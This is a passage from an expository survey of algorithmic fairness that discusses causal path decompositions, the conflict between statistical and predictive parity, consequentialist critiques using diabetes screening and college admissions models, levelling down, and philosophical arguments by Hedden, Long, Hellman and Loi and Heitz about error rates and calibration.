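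The split between direct and mediated effects is less clear when the attribute changes how much a mediator matters. Suppose women have 1 year of experience and men have 2, and each year adds $1,000 to a woman's pay and $2,000 to a man's. Women then earn $1,000 and men $4,000. Changing the rate of pay first gives a direct effect of $1,000 and a mediated effect of $2,000. Changing experience first reverses these amounts. *Causal Fairness Analysis* recommends averaging the two orders, which here assigns $1,500 to each effect.

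An average effect of zero also does not prove that a path is inactive. In another example from *Causal Fairness Analysis*, a company is 20 percentage points less likely to hire women than men among younger applicants, and the reverse among older ones. With equal numbers of younger and older applicants, the direct effect of sex averages zero, although sex affects every applicant's chances. Calculating the effect separately for each age group reveals the discrimination.

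The same work analyses the salaries of US government employees in 2018, when men earned about $14,000 a year more than women. It attributes $9,980 to the direct effect and $5,126 to mediators such as education, family status and type of work. The effect through age, race and nationality was smaller than either. "Direct" here means only that the effect did not run through a recorded mediator. If women and men negotiated differently and the data did not record it, any resulting difference in pay would be included in the $9,980.

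### When paths offset each other

Suppose a company trains a model on past salaries to set new ones. Performance ratings average 5 for men and 7 for women. Managers have paid men $1,000 per rating point, and women $2,000 less than men with the same rating. With A = 1 for women and pay in thousands, the model learns Ŷ = W − 2A, where W is the rating. The direct effect of being a woman is −2 and the effect mediated by ratings is +2, so average predicted pay is $5,000 for both groups.

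A man and a woman who are both rated 7 receive different predictions, $7,000 for him and $5,000 for her. Yet if ratings vary equally within each group and the rest of pay is random, the predictor satisfies the statistical criteria of demographic parity, equalized odds and predictive parity, because the groups' actual salaries have the same distribution. It is also counterfactually fair if being a woman adds 2 points to every woman's rating, because the woman rated 7 would have been rated 5 as a man and her predicted salary would still have been $5,000. *Causal Fairness Analysis* uses a similar example, with effects of 1 and −1, to criticise counterfactual fairness.

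Removing only the direct effect gives Ŷ = W. The man and the woman rated 7 now both receive $7,000, but women's average rating is 7 and men's is 5, so women receive $2,000 more on average. Equal pay for equal ratings requires this change, but someone who cares only about the total effect would object to it.

Which of them is right depends on what the ratings measure. If they measure performance, women have been underpaid. If supervisors inflate women's ratings by 2 points, the lower pay at a given rating only corrects for the inflation. The fair insurance price, X − A, has the same structure, with a direct effect of −1 and a mediated effect of +1. In that case the offset is a remedy, because the racial difference in liking for red cars is unrelated to accidents. The effects can be the same size whether the offset is a remedy or an injury, so someone has to judge the mediator.

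Exact offsets may be rare in real pay data, but methods that force the gap to zero create them. *Causal Fairness Analysis* proves that, for linear models with randomly chosen coefficients, the most accurate linear predictor with a gap of zero almost never has direct, mediated and spurious effects that are all zero. It also applies three standard gap-reduction methods to the Broward County data. All three reduced the gap substantially but did not reliably bring the separate effects to zero.

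### Effects along chosen paths

An employer might accept some mediators and not others. Suppose that of the $3,000 mediated effect in the earlier pay example, $1,000 runs through training, which the employer accepts, and $2,000 through career breaks for childcare, which it does not. The path-specific effect through career breaks is the change in average pay when career breaks respond to a change of sex but training and the direct path do not.

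*Fair Inference on Outcomes* (Razieh Nabi and Ilya Shpitser, 2018) and *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness* (Silvia Chiappa, 2019) built fairness criteria from path-specific effects. Chiappa used these effects to measure the impact of potentially discriminatory mechanisms, according to *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2025). The criterion requires the effect along each discriminatory path to be zero and does not restrict effects along other paths.

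That last feature creates a loophole. Suppose a court forbids the direct effect in the pay example, where the employer pays men $2,000 more because they are men. The employer could give experience more weight until the mediated effect rose from 3 to 5, which would keep the total gap at 7 without opening a forbidden path.

### From statistical parity to predictive parity

Plečko and Bareinboim, in *Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity*, add a rule for the permissible paths. The effect along a forbidden path must be zero in the predictions, and the effect along a permissible path must be the same in the predictions as in the real outcome. The employer may keep a mediated effect of 3 but may not raise it to 5. For the pay example, the rule gives these targets, in thousands of dollars:

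| Permissible paths | Direct effect | Mediated effect | Spurious effect | Gap in predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Through mediators | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Through mediators and confounders | 0 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| All | 2 | 3 | 2 | 7 |

If no causal path is permissible, the groups' average predictions must be equal. For yes/no predictions, this is demographic parity, which Plečko and Bareinboim call statistical parity. If every path is permissible, the target is predictive parity, which requires the outcome to have the same distribution in every group among people with the same prediction. They apply this term to scores as well as yes/no predictions.

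Predictive parity requires a predictor to pass on the full real effect of the attribute A, as a linear example shows. Suppose the outcome is Y = 2A + V, where V is a known feature unrelated to the group. The predictor Ŷ = 2A + V gives a prediction of 5 to members of group 1 with V = 3 and to members of group 0 with V = 5, and both have an outcome of 5. If the predictor ignored the group and returned V, people with a prediction of 5 would have an outcome of 7 in group 1 and 5 in group 0, which violates predictive parity.

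The rule does not guarantee predictive parity by itself, because it constrains only averages. Suppose the direct path is the only one, and outcomes are positive for 50% of one group and 20% of another. A predictor assigns each member of the first group a score of 0.2 or 0.8 by coin toss, and everyone in the second group 0.2. The average scores reproduce the real gap of 30 points. Yet among people who score 0.2, the outcome is positive for 50% of the first group and 20% of the second. When every path is permissible, choosing the most accurate predictor that satisfies the rule does guarantee predictive parity, because that predictor is the unconstrained optimum, which has this property.

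Plečko and Bareinboim applied the rule to Broward County, comparing non-white with white defendants. They imagined a court that permits the path through age and sex but forbids both the direct path and the path through juvenile offences, prior offences and the degree of the charge. They then built a predictor adjusted to meet these requirements. The table gives their estimates in percentage points, with signs chosen so that the parts add up to the gap. The 95% margins range from about 1 to 3 points.

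| Part of the gap | Recorded re-offending | COMPAS | Adjusted predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | −0.1 | 6.0 | −0.7 |
| Mediated | 5.1 | 7.7 | 0.2 |
| Spurious | 3.2 | 3.8 | 2.8 |

COMPAS fails on both forbidden paths, the direct and the mediated. The adjusted predictor passes because its direct and mediated effects are statistically indistinguishable from zero and its spurious effect is close to the one in recorded re-offending. COMPAS might have failed even if the court had permitted the mediators, since its estimated mediated effect is larger than the one in recorded re-offending.

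The direct effect of 6 points includes any influence of race that runs through facts the dataset leaves out, so it does not prove that COMPAS used race. The split into effects also depends on the causal diagram. Rho and colleagues, who inferred possible diagrams partly from the data, emphasise a spurious effect when they compare African-American defendants with all others.

Plečko and Bareinboim also tried four lists of permissible paths on the same data. The predictor with no permissible paths had the smallest group gap and the largest violation of predictive parity. The predictor with paths through both mediators and confounders permitted had the largest gap and the smallest violation, and the other two fell in between. Accuracy also varied with the list.

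### What the reconciliation leaves in conflict

Plečko and Bareinboim conclude that demographic parity and predictive parity are the two ends of a spectrum, and that a designer need not choose entirely one or the other. This makes disagreements clearer, because someone who demands demographic parity for a pay model can now say whether they object to the effect of experience, of age, or only of sex itself, and an opponent can respond to that specific objection.

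The impossibility theorem still holds. When base rates differ, no predictor satisfies both demographic parity and predictive parity, and one that closes only some pathways will usually satisfy neither. In the pay example with offsetting paths, the original predictor satisfied both because average pay was equal. After the company removes the direct effect, women's predictions average $2,000 more than men's, which violates demographic parity. Among people with the same prediction, the salaries that managers actually paid differ by $2,000, which violates predictive parity. A supporter of the causal view has to say that neither violation matters here because the salaries were unfair.

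The reconciliation also does not cover equalized odds, the criterion behind ProPublica's side of the COMPAS dispute. Chouldechova's identity depends on base rates, not on the causal paths that produced them. Even if every cause of a difference in re-offending were permissible, a tool with predictive parity would still have unequal error rates, except in the theorem's special cases.

Kusner and colleagues have a more radical answer to that conflict. They argue that if the attribute affects the outcome, the outcome is the wrong target, and they would instead predict the closest substitute that the attribute does not affect. Base rates for the substitute are equal by construction, as in the FiND world of Leininger and colleagues. Equal opportunity and predictive parity therefore no longer conflict for the substitute, though they still conflict for the actual outcomes.

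People can also agree on the causal diagram but disagree about which pathways must be closed, as they do about the pathway through department choice at Berkeley. Plečko and Bareinboim's rule turns each side's judgement into an exact criterion, and the two criteria require different decisions when applied to the Berkeley admissions figures.

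## The view that decisions should be judged by their consequences

A causal criterion specifies which effects of race or sex to remove, but it doesn't establish whether removing them makes anyone better off. In *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues (2023) argue that designers should first ask whether anyone will be better off. They judge an algorithm like any other policy, by how it helps and harms the people it affects. They object to using fairness criteria as design rules because enforcing one can harm the people it is meant to protect.

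### Screening for diabetes

Their simplest example is a blood test for diabetes. The test takes money and time and causes some discomfort, and early treatment helps people who turn out to have the disease. As in pretrial detention, the best rule is a single risk threshold, which here equals the burden of the test divided by the value of early treatment. If early treatment is worth 50 times the burden of the test, people with a risk above 2% should be tested. Clinics could in principle test everyone, so testing one person does not prevent another from being tested.

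Medical researchers have suggested screening people for diabetes if their risk is above 1.5%. Corbett-Davies and colleagues estimated this risk from age, body mass index and race in a survey of about 15,000 US adults. About 11% of the Asian Americans and 9% of the White Americans had diabetes, but 81% of the Asian Americans and 69% of the White Americans were above the threshold. Screening everyone above it therefore violates demographic parity. It also gives unequal false positive rates, 79% for Asian Americans and 67% for White Americans.

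Doctors could screen 75% of each group by raising the threshold to 2.2% for Asian Americans and lowering it to 1% for White Americans. If the burden of the test is 1 unit, a 1.5% threshold implies a treatment benefit of about 67 units. An Asian American with a 2% risk would miss a test with an expected benefit of 1.33 units, and a White American with a 1.2% risk would take a test with an expected benefit of 0.80 units. In both groups, everyone whose screening decision changes is worse off in expectation.

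Leaving race out of the risk model has a similar effect. Asian Americans are more likely to have diabetes than White Americans of the same age and body mass index, so a race-blind score of 1.5% corresponds to a real risk of about 3% for Asian patients and 1% for White patients. Corbett-Davies and colleagues accept that race-blind models can have social and political benefits that outweigh this loss of accuracy, and that the loss is sometimes small.

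They also prove that for almost every set of group risk distributions, no policy that maximizes utility satisfies demographic parity or equal false positive rates. They conclude that unequal error rates reflect the shapes of those distributions more than how well the decisions serve anyone. Screening suits this argument well because each patient's interests match the policy's goal and the disease is easier to verify than a crime.

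### A college with two goals

College admissions are harder, because places are limited and people disagree about what the college should aim for. *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues, 2022) examines whether a fairness criterion could settle such a disagreement, using a simulated college with 100,000 applicants and room for half of them.

A third of the applicants in the model belong to a target group that has had fewer educational opportunities on average. Race affects opportunities, and opportunities affect preparation and test scores. The admissions committee sees only race and test score. Graduation depends on preparation and admission. An applicant whose preparation is average for the target group has a 50% chance of earning a degree if admitted and a 38% chance if rejected, since rejected applicants can graduate elsewhere.

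The value of admitting an applicant with features x is

u(x) = P(graduates if admitted, given x) + λ × (1 if in the target group, otherwise 0),

where λ is the weight on diversity. Nilforoshan and colleagues set it to 1/4, so a target-group applicant with a 50% chance of graduating counts as much as another applicant with a 75% chance. They then found the most valuable policy that satisfies each of five causal criteria.

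| Criterion | What it requires of the college |
|---|---|
| Counterfactual equalized odds | Equal admission rates across groups among applicants who would graduate if admitted, and among those who would not |
| Conditional principal fairness | Equal admission rates across groups among applicants who share certain features and would have the same outcomes if admitted and if rejected |
| Counterfactual predictive parity | Among rejected applicants, an equal share in each group who would have graduated if admitted |
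| Counterfactual fairness | The same chance of admission as if the applicant's race had been different |
| Path-specific fairness | The same chance of admission as if race had been different along chosen causal paths only |

For each of the five policies, the college could have chosen another that admitted more of the target group and also produced more graduates. Corbett-Davies and colleagues ran a larger version, with a million applicants and room for a quarter of them, and found the same pattern.

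### Why these policies are dominated

A simulation's results depend on its equations, so Nilforoshan and colleagues also proved a general theorem. It concerns decision makers who may disagree about diversity but agree on which applicants would be worth admitting if there were room for everyone, and on how to rank the applicants within each group. Decision makers who use the formula above with different values of λ meet both conditions. A policy is strongly Pareto dominated if the college has an alternative, within the same number of places, that every one of these decision makers prefers.

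Any policy that is not dominated must use a threshold on the probability of graduating within each group. The argument is similar to the one for pretrial detention. If a policy rejects an applicant who is more likely to graduate than an admitted applicant from the same group, swapping the two increases the expected number of graduates and leaves diversity unchanged. Every decision maker would therefore prefer the swap, whatever their λ.

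With two groups, the college sets two thresholds, but it must fill exactly the available places, so choosing one threshold determines the other. Counterfactual equalized odds requires two equalities, one for applicants who would graduate and one for those who would not. The college can choose thresholds that satisfy one of these, but the other then holds only by coincidence. Otherwise, the college can meet the criterion only by abandoning thresholds and rejecting some applicants in favor of weaker ones from the same group. The same reasoning applies to ordinary equalized odds, and Nilforoshan and colleagues prove similar results for conditional principal fairness and path-specific fairness.

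The theorem holds for "almost every" distribution of applicants, which excludes such coincidences. If there are finitely many combinations of features and outcomes, a distribution lists the share of applicants with each combination and can be pictured as a point in space. The exceptions take up no volume in that space, just as a line takes up no area in a square. When features are continuous, the space has infinitely many dimensions and ordinary volume is not defined, so the proof uses a generalization called prevalence.

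If two groups have nearly the same distribution of risks or talents, a policy that satisfies equalized odds may be dominated by only a trivial margin.

The theorem also doesn't cover demographic parity, which requires only one equality, as do equal false positive rates and counterfactual predictive parity. With the limit on places, a policy has two conditions to meet and two thresholds to set, and an undominated policy can sometimes meet both conditions. For some value of λ, a committee member may even prefer the balance that demographic parity produces. Counterfactual predictive parity does worse in this college, where the target group has a lower graduation rate. Nilforoshan and colleagues prove that it leads to dominated policies in a family of such cases.

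### How a causal criterion becomes a lottery

In the simulation, the college could satisfy counterfactual fairness only by admitting applicants at random. The criterion requires applicants with a given race and score to have the same chance of admission, on average, as they would have had as members of the other group. Race affects different people's scores by different amounts, so applicants who share a score would have had many different scores in the other group.

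Suppose the highest chance of admission is 90%, and people in one group who score 70 have it. If they had belonged to the other group, their scores would have covered every possible value, and their chances would have to average 90%. Since nobody's chance is above 90%, every score in the other group must carry a chance of exactly 90%. Someone in the first group who scores 30 would therefore have had a 90% chance in the other group, whatever their score there, so their actual chance must also be 90%. Whatever the highest chance is, everyone must have it, and it is 50% if the college has room for half the applicants.

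Nilforoshan and colleagues report that path-specific fairness leads to the same lottery when it conditions on everything the committee sees and closes only the path from race through education to test score. Their proof also changes the race that the committee sees. If the committee may still use race directly, which closing that one path seems to allow, the argument implies that applicants of the same race have the same chance of admission, but that chance can differ between races. Either way, the college must ignore test scores. If the committee also knew applicants' ages, and race did not affect age, it could use age but still not test scores.

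The argument fails if race changes everyone's score by the same amount, because each score then has exactly one counterpart in the other group. If belonging to the target group lowers every score by 5 points, the college can satisfy the criterion by setting a threshold of 55 for that group and 60 for everyone else. In the car insurance example of Kusner and colleagues, race likewise shifts everyone's liking for red cars equally. Nilforoshan and colleagues expect such uniform effects to be rare.

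Conditioning on fewer features also avoids the lottery. Some versions of path-specific fairness require chances to match only on average within broad classes of applicants, so a high chance at one score can offset a low chance at another. Policies that satisfy these versions are still usually dominated. But the theorem applies only when there are at least two such classes, so it does not cover criteria that constrain only an average over the whole population, such as Plečko and Bareinboim's rule. Corbett-Davies and colleagues expect dominance in some cases outside the theorem's conditions.

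### The fairness-accuracy frontier

Pareto dominance in the college model is based on graduates and diversity. Liang, Lu and Mu (2021), in *Algorithm Design*, instead use the two groups' average errors and the difference between them, counting a smaller difference as fairer. One algorithm beats another if it does at least as well on both groups' errors and on the difference, and better on at least one of the three. The fairness-accuracy frontier contains every pair of errors that no available algorithm beats. It includes the choices of a utilitarian, who minimizes total error, a Rawlsian, who minimizes the worse-off group's error, and an egalitarian, who minimizes the difference.

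Depending on the inputs, this frontier may include points that are worse for both groups than other points on it. Liang and colleagues call inputs group-balanced if the algorithm that is best for each group gives that group a lower error than the other group. For example, frequent changes of address might indicate good credit among high earners, who move for better jobs, and bad credit among low earners, who move after evictions. An algorithm that interprets these moves in the way that suits one group then misjudges the other. With group-balanced inputs, fairness can never justify raising both groups' errors. Other inputs are group-skewed, typically because they are more informative about one group. With these inputs, an egalitarian may choose to raise both groups' errors.

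In one of their examples with group-skewed inputs, a test correctly classifies three quarters of one group and two thirds of the other. Half of each group is positive. With 1,200 people in each group, following the test produces 300 errors in the first group and 400 in the second, and nothing else in the data can reduce either number.

| Rule | Errors in first group | Errors in second group |
|---|---|---|
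| Follow the test | 300 | 400 |
| Equal errors, group known | 400 | 400 |
| Equal errors, group unknown | 600 | 600 |

If the designer knows each person's group, the way to equalize errors that adds the fewest mistakes is to reverse the predictions for 200 randomly chosen people in the first group. About 150 of those predictions were right and 50 were wrong, so errors rise by about 100. Nobody in the second group receives a better prediction. If the designer does not know the groups, errors are equal only when the predictions are no better than a coin toss, which harms both groups.

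Liang and colleagues prove that when the group is known, every point on the frontier gives the worse-off group its lowest achievable error. Hiding group membership can therefore hurt the people it is meant to help. They also consider a regulator who controls the inputs but not the algorithm. Excluding group membership makes every type of designer worse off if the permitted inputs are group-balanced, but may benefit some designers if the inputs are group-skewed. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) extends the frontier to data that record outcomes for only some people, as when a bank observes repayment only for applicants it approved.

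### Levelling down

Making one group worse off without helping anyone else is called levelling down. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, 2023) argues that standard fairness methods level down by default. Its example is a hypothetical tool that predicts lung cancer and misses more cases among Black patients than among white ones. The developers can relabel some Black patients whose "low risk" label is uncertain as high risk, which lowers accuracy but catches more cancers. If a gap remains, they can close it by relabelling some white patients as low risk, but then more white patients go undiagnosed and no Black patient benefits.

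A parity condition requires two rates to be equal but does not specify their level. Developers usually choose the most accurate model that satisfies the condition, and changing the least certain predictions reduces accuracy the least. Suppose a tool catches 80% of cancers in one group and 60% in the other. Equalizing the rates at 70% may require changing only uncertain predictions in both groups, while raising the second group's rate to 80% would require changing more confident ones.

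Mittelstadt and colleagues ran sample code from two popular toolkits, Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360, on income and credit data. Both toolkits raised the lower group's rate and reduced the higher group's. The researchers acknowledge that these tests do not show whether the reductions were avoidable. They also cite research on computer vision in which most fairness methods narrowed the gap in true positive rates but lowered the average rate for every group.

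The complaint does not apply to every parity condition. When a college has a fixed number of places, admitting more people from one group means admitting fewer from another, so the loss to one group is a gain to the other. But when clinics have room for more patients, screening fewer people from one group for cancer does not allow them to screen more from another.

Philosophers had already debated levelling down as an objection to equality. A strict egalitarian, who thinks inequality is bad in itself, must say that abolishing public housing improves matters in one respect, because nobody would have more of it than anyone else. Most egalitarians also care about welfare, so they can reject such a policy overall. But Liang and colleagues cite an experiment in which 31% of subjects chose more equal payments that left everyone with less.

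Levelling down can also have effects that error rates do not measure. Jackson, Mississippi, closed its public swimming pools rather than integrate them, which treated everyone alike but expressed contempt for Black residents. Benton County, Oregon, stopped issuing marriage licences to all couples while the state's marriage law was in dispute, in support of same-sex couples' right to marry. Mittelstadt and colleagues think that levelling down can be justified as protest or as a way to remove an entrenched advantage, but that these reasons rarely apply to predictive models. They propose minimum rates instead, such as requiring a model to catch at least a certain share of cancers in every group.

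### Rights, rankings and weights

A supporter of fairness criteria can reply that a criterion expresses a right, and that a right holds whether or not respecting it improves outcomes. Courts exclude forced confessions even when admitting them would convict more guilty people. Similarly, someone might hold that a college may not let race lower an applicant's chances, even if the result is fewer graduates and less diversity. Corbett-Davies and colleagues allow that a person could prefer such rules on principle, and that fair procedures may also build trust, but they object that proponents of mathematical criteria have often not stated the principle.

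The reply supports some criteria better than others. A right to face the same standard as everyone else supports a single risk threshold, but it does not explain why false positive rates should be equal. The lottery result is a problem for anyone who bases counterfactual fairness on a right, because few people who object to racial bias in test scores want colleges to ignore preparation altogether. Someone who holds this view would need to defend a weaker criterion and explain why it captures the right.

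The dominance theorem also depends on decision makers agreeing about how to rank people within a group. They might disagree even in the simulated college, where an applicant from the target group with average preparation has a 50% chance of a degree if admitted and 38% if rejected. For a much better prepared applicant, the chances are about 88% and 82%. Someone who wants the college to have as many graduates as possible prefers the second applicant. Someone who wants admission to make the most difference prefers the first, whose chances rise by 12 points instead of 6. If a committee includes both people, one may favor a policy that the other considers wasteful, and the theorem no longer shows that everyone would prefer an alternative.

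Even with an agreed ranking, someone has to choose the weights. The college's formula does not determine whether λ should be 0, 1/4 or 1, and each value leads to a different class of students. Nilforoshan and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to learn what people prefer and to estimate the effects of decisions. Corbett-Davies and colleagues suggest using democratic methods, and point to surveys that asked a diverse sample of Americans how to balance competing goals when algorithms allocate government benefits. Such surveys can show how much weight the public gives each goal, but a majority may give too little weight to a minority's losses.

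## Which of the conflicting criteria fairness requires

Someone who defends a fairness criterion as a right must specify which one, because the incompatibility theorems rule out satisfying all of them. If fairness required both predictive parity and equalized odds, nearly every imperfect predictor would be unfair whenever base rates differ, and its designer could only choose whom to wrong. Berk and colleagues drew a similar conclusion, writing that complete race or gender neutrality is unachievable. But if fairness requires only one of the two, the designer can satisfy that one, and the theorems pose no moral dilemma. A court that gave up accuracy for the other criterion would then need some justification besides fairness. *What Should We Do when Our Ideas of Fairness Conflict?* lists prioritizing some measures over others as one response to the theorems, alongside technical relaxations.

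Violating a fairness criterion may be unfair in itself, or it may only indicate unfairness, as a fever indicates an infection. Adjusting a predictor until its error rates match does not necessarily remove whatever made them differ, just as lowering a fever may not cure the infection.

### People, coins and rooms

A single fair predictor that violates a criterion shows that the criterion is not necessary for fairness. Hedden (2021) constructs such a predictor in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*. Each person receives a random coin, labeled with its true chance of landing heads, and is then randomly assigned to room A or room B. The predictor uses each label as the person's score and predicts heads if the score is above 0.5. It ignores the rooms, and no other predictor can be expected to do as well.

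Room A has 12 people with coins labelled 0.75 and 8 with coins labelled 0.125. Room B has 10 people with coins labelled 0.6 and 10 with coins labelled 0.4. Suppose the coins with each label land heads at exactly the labelled rate.

| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate (share whose coin lands heads) | 50% | 50% |
| Average score of people whose coin lands heads | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| Average score of people whose coin lands tails | 0.31 | 0.48 |
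| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |
| Predictions of heads that are right | 75% | 60% |
| Predictions of tails that are right | 87.5% | 60% |
| False positive rate divided by false negative rate | 3 | 1 |
| Overall error rate | 20% | 40% |
| Share predicted to land heads | 60% | 50% |
| Predicted heads divided by actual heads | 1.2 | 1 |

Every row after the first corresponds to a fairness criterion, and the predictor violates all ten. Of the eleven criteria that Hedden considers, it satisfies only calibration within groups, which is guaranteed here because the score is the true chance. Base rates are equal, so the theorems do not make any of these violations unavoidable. The designer could avoid them all by ignoring the labels and making the same prediction for everyone, but would then be wrong about half the people in each room.

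Most of the coins in room A have a chance of heads far from 0.5, which makes them easy to predict, while all of the coins in room B are close to 0.5 and hard to predict. A group's error rate is an average over its members, so it depends on how predictable they are as well as on how the predictor treats them.

### Whether risks are like coins

Hedden accepts that race differs from room membership. Nobody has oppressed people for being in room B. The rooms have no direct or mediated effect on anyone's score, whereas race affects schooling, contact with the police and prior convictions. The example therefore leaves out the kind of disparity people mostly disagree about.

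A second version of the argument answers part of this objection. Suppose a calibrated algorithm scores real people, some of whom have a high risk of re-offending because of past injustice, and these people are assigned to the two rooms at random. The error rates may differ between the rooms, yet the algorithm treats nobody unfairly because of their room. An unjust history is therefore not enough to make unequal error rates unfair. But the rooms played no part in that history, so a critic can retreat to a narrower claim that neither version refutes, which is that error rates must be equal between groups when belonging to one of them caused the unjust disadvantage.

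*People Are Not Coins* also points out that a coin's label describes that coin alone, whereas a risk score is inferred from other people's records. Its authors' summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute agrees that the criteria are not necessary for every automated system but holds that they might be for some of the most widely used ones. To complete this reply, a critic also needs a reason to think that fairness requires equal error rates in those systems.

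Suppose an official had given the people in room A coins loaded towards heads, and anyone whose coin lands heads is fined. The labels would still be accurate. On Hedden's view, the unfairness would lie in the official's action and the fines, not in the reading of the labels, so the correction should be made there. Hedden compares this to a congestion charge that burdens poor drivers. The better response is often to keep the charge and cut income tax for low earners. If such a remedy is politically impossible, there may be good reason to change or abandon a predictor that is fair in itself.

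The verdict also depends on what it means to treat someone unfairly because of their group. Hedden suggests a causal reading, on which group membership must cause or explain the treatment. Hedden notes that this reading is broad, and it could cover effects that run through a mediator. The coin predictor is fair even on this reading, but a risk tool that uses prior convictions might not be, so the coin example does not settle whether a mediated disparity is unfair.

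### Which section a student would choose

Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, argues against equal false positive rates as a criterion of fairness. In the paper's example, the false positive rate in grading is 10% in one section of a course and 40% in the other. An even-handed grader could produce this difference, even though it looks like bias against the second section. Suppose the grader wrongly fails none of the clearly good essays and half of the good essays that are hard to judge. If a fifth of the good essays in the first section are hard to judge, and four fifths of those in the second, the rates are 10% and 40%.

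A student with a given essay has no reason to prefer either section, because the grader would grade it the same way in both. To equalize the rates, the grader would have to be more lenient with one section or harsher with the other, so two identical essays could receive different grades. The same reasoning answers ProPublica's argument about the people COMPAS wrongly labelled, because a defendant's chance of a wrong label depends on their own features and not on the average for their group.

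In Long's argument, the student changes section but the essay stays the same. Someone born into another racial group would not have had the same schooling or police record, and a person imagining that change might well prefer the group with the lower false positive rate. Long shows that unequal rates need not wrong a person with a given record, but does not address complaints about how the person came to have that record. Long also assumes that the grader ignores the section, and Plečko and Bareinboim's estimate of a 6-point direct effect leaves some doubt that COMPAS was even-handed in this way.

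### Unequal errors as a sign

Long allows that unequal false positive rates can matter indirectly. Hellman (2020), in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, explains one way error rates could do so, starting from the difference between belief and action. A mother finds a bat in the house where her baby sleeps. The doctor thinks the baby is very unlikely to have rabies but recommends treatment anyway, because untreated rabies is fatal. A juror who is 75% sure that John punched Bill should find John liable in a civil case but acquit him in a criminal one. In both examples, the right action depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be as well as on the evidence. Hellman concludes that predictive parity, which concerns what a judge should believe about a labelled defendant, is poorly suited to measuring fair treatment.

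Hellman looks instead at the false positive rate divided by the false negative rate. Criminal courts accept many wrongful acquittals to avoid one wrongful conviction, while airport security accepts many needless searches to avoid missing one terrorist. If a court required proof beyond reasonable doubt for white defendants but only a balance of probabilities for Black ones, everyone would recognise this as racial discrimination. A difference between racial groups in the ratio of the two error rates could also be a sign of discrimination. In the COMPAS table, the ratio is 1.6 for Black defendants and 0.5 for white defendants, as if wrongly releasing someone were a worse mistake when the person is Black.

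Hellman acknowledges that this appearance is misleading. The coin predictor has ratios of 3 and 1 even though it applies the same cutoff to everyone. Different base rates have a similar effect. Suppose everyone has a calibrated score of either 0.2 or 0.8, and a predictor flags those with 0.8. Half of one group scores 0.8, compared with a fifth of the other.

| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
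| Base rate | 50% | 32% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 6% |
| False negative rate | 20% | 50% |
| Positive predictions that are right | 80% | 80% |

The ratio is 1 in the first group and about 0.12 in the second, even though the predictor gives mistakes the same weight in both groups. Similar gaps arise more generally. *Algorithmic Fairness with Monotone Likelihood Ratios* (2025) shows that, with calibrated scores and one cutoff, the first group has the higher false positive rate and the lower false negative rate if it becomes steadily more common, relative to the second, as scores rise.

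A lack of parity is therefore at most a sign of unfairness. Hellman gives two reasons to treat it as a sign when the groups have a history of discrimination. The data may be wrong, for instance if police arrest one group's offenders more often. Even if the data are accurate, the predictor may compound an earlier injustice. If people abused as children are more likely to re-offend, a parole board that counts childhood abuse against them makes them suffer again for what someone did to them. A predictor that uses schooling could also compound an injustice if Black defendants left school early because their schools were worse.

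A difference in error ratios between groups is weak evidence that a tool is biased, because an unbiased tool that applies a single standard to accurate data also produces one when the groups have different risks. An auditor who already knows that recorded base rates differ learns little more from finding that error ratios differ too. Hellman replies that the ratio shows how base rates affect real people, which makes it more important to get those rates right. That is a good reason to spend money on checking arrest records, but checking them requires other evidence.

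Compounding injustice is a more serious charge, because it does not depend on errors in the data or on the error ratio. A parole board would compound an injustice by penalising people for having been abused as children, even if abuse were equally common in every racial group and all error rates matched. The complaint is about what caused the person to have the trait.

### Whether calibration is required

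The coin example does not rule out calibration as a requirement of fairness, but it does not show that fairness requires calibration either. Hedden briefly argues for this requirement. If calibration fails, the same score is evidence of a different risk depending on a person's group, which seems to amount to treating people differently because of their group. Hedden adds that fairness may require only that a score mean the same thing in every group, not that a score of 0.7 correspond to a risk of exactly 70%.

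Even the weaker requirement can conflict with ignoring group membership. Suppose the coins have no labels, but we know that everyone in room A has a coin with a 10% chance of heads and everyone in room B has a coin with a 30% chance. A predictor that ignores the rooms must give everyone the same score, so that score corresponds to a 10% chance of heads in room A and a 30% chance in room B. Hedden would let the predictor use the rooms.

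Loi and Heitz (2022) argue in *Is calibration a fairness requirement?* that the answer depends on how the score is used. They count a practice as unfair if it treats people worse because they belong to a socially salient group and if practices of that kind leave the group worse off. Their full definition also covers treatment motivated by animosity or a belief that a group is inferior. They describe one case in which miscalibration is unfair by this definition and one in which it is not.

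In the first example, Ann and Bob choose films using a service that tells each of them the chance that they will enjoy a film. Watching a film they enjoy is worth 1, watching one they dislike is worth −1, and not watching is worth 0. If the true chance is p, watching is worth 2p − 1 on average, so they should watch whenever p exceeds one half. If p is spread evenly between 0 and 1, Ann, whose scores are calibrated, gains an average of 0.25 per recommendation. Suppose Bob's scores are too high by 0.2. He then watches every film with a true chance above 0.3 and gains an average of only 0.21. If the service's scores are miscalibrated for men in general, the miscalibration makes men worse off than women.

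Equal error rates would not protect Bob, because men and women could make equally many mistakes while the men's mistakes led to larger losses. The average loss from wrongly watching a film is 0.8 if the film has a 10% chance of pleasing him, but only 0.2 if it has a 40% chance.

In the second case, a judge decides on parole using calibrated risk scores, but sets different cutoffs for men and women so that error rates match. The labels "high risk" and "low risk" therefore mean different things for the two sexes. Loi and Heitz count one unit of harm for each prisoner who would not re-offend but stays in prison. Among all prisoners who would not re-offend, the average harm equals the false positive rate, which is the same for men and women. Neither sex is worse off, so on their definition the judge does not discriminate.

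That conclusion depends on averaging only over people who would not re-offend. If 50% of men and 20% of women would re-offend, and the judge wrongly keeps 20% of the rest of each group in prison, then 10% of all men and 16% of all women suffer the harm. Loi and Heitz suggest that their choice may be morally justified because people who will re-offend and people who will not deserve different treatment. A defender of a single standard would also object to the separate cutoffs.

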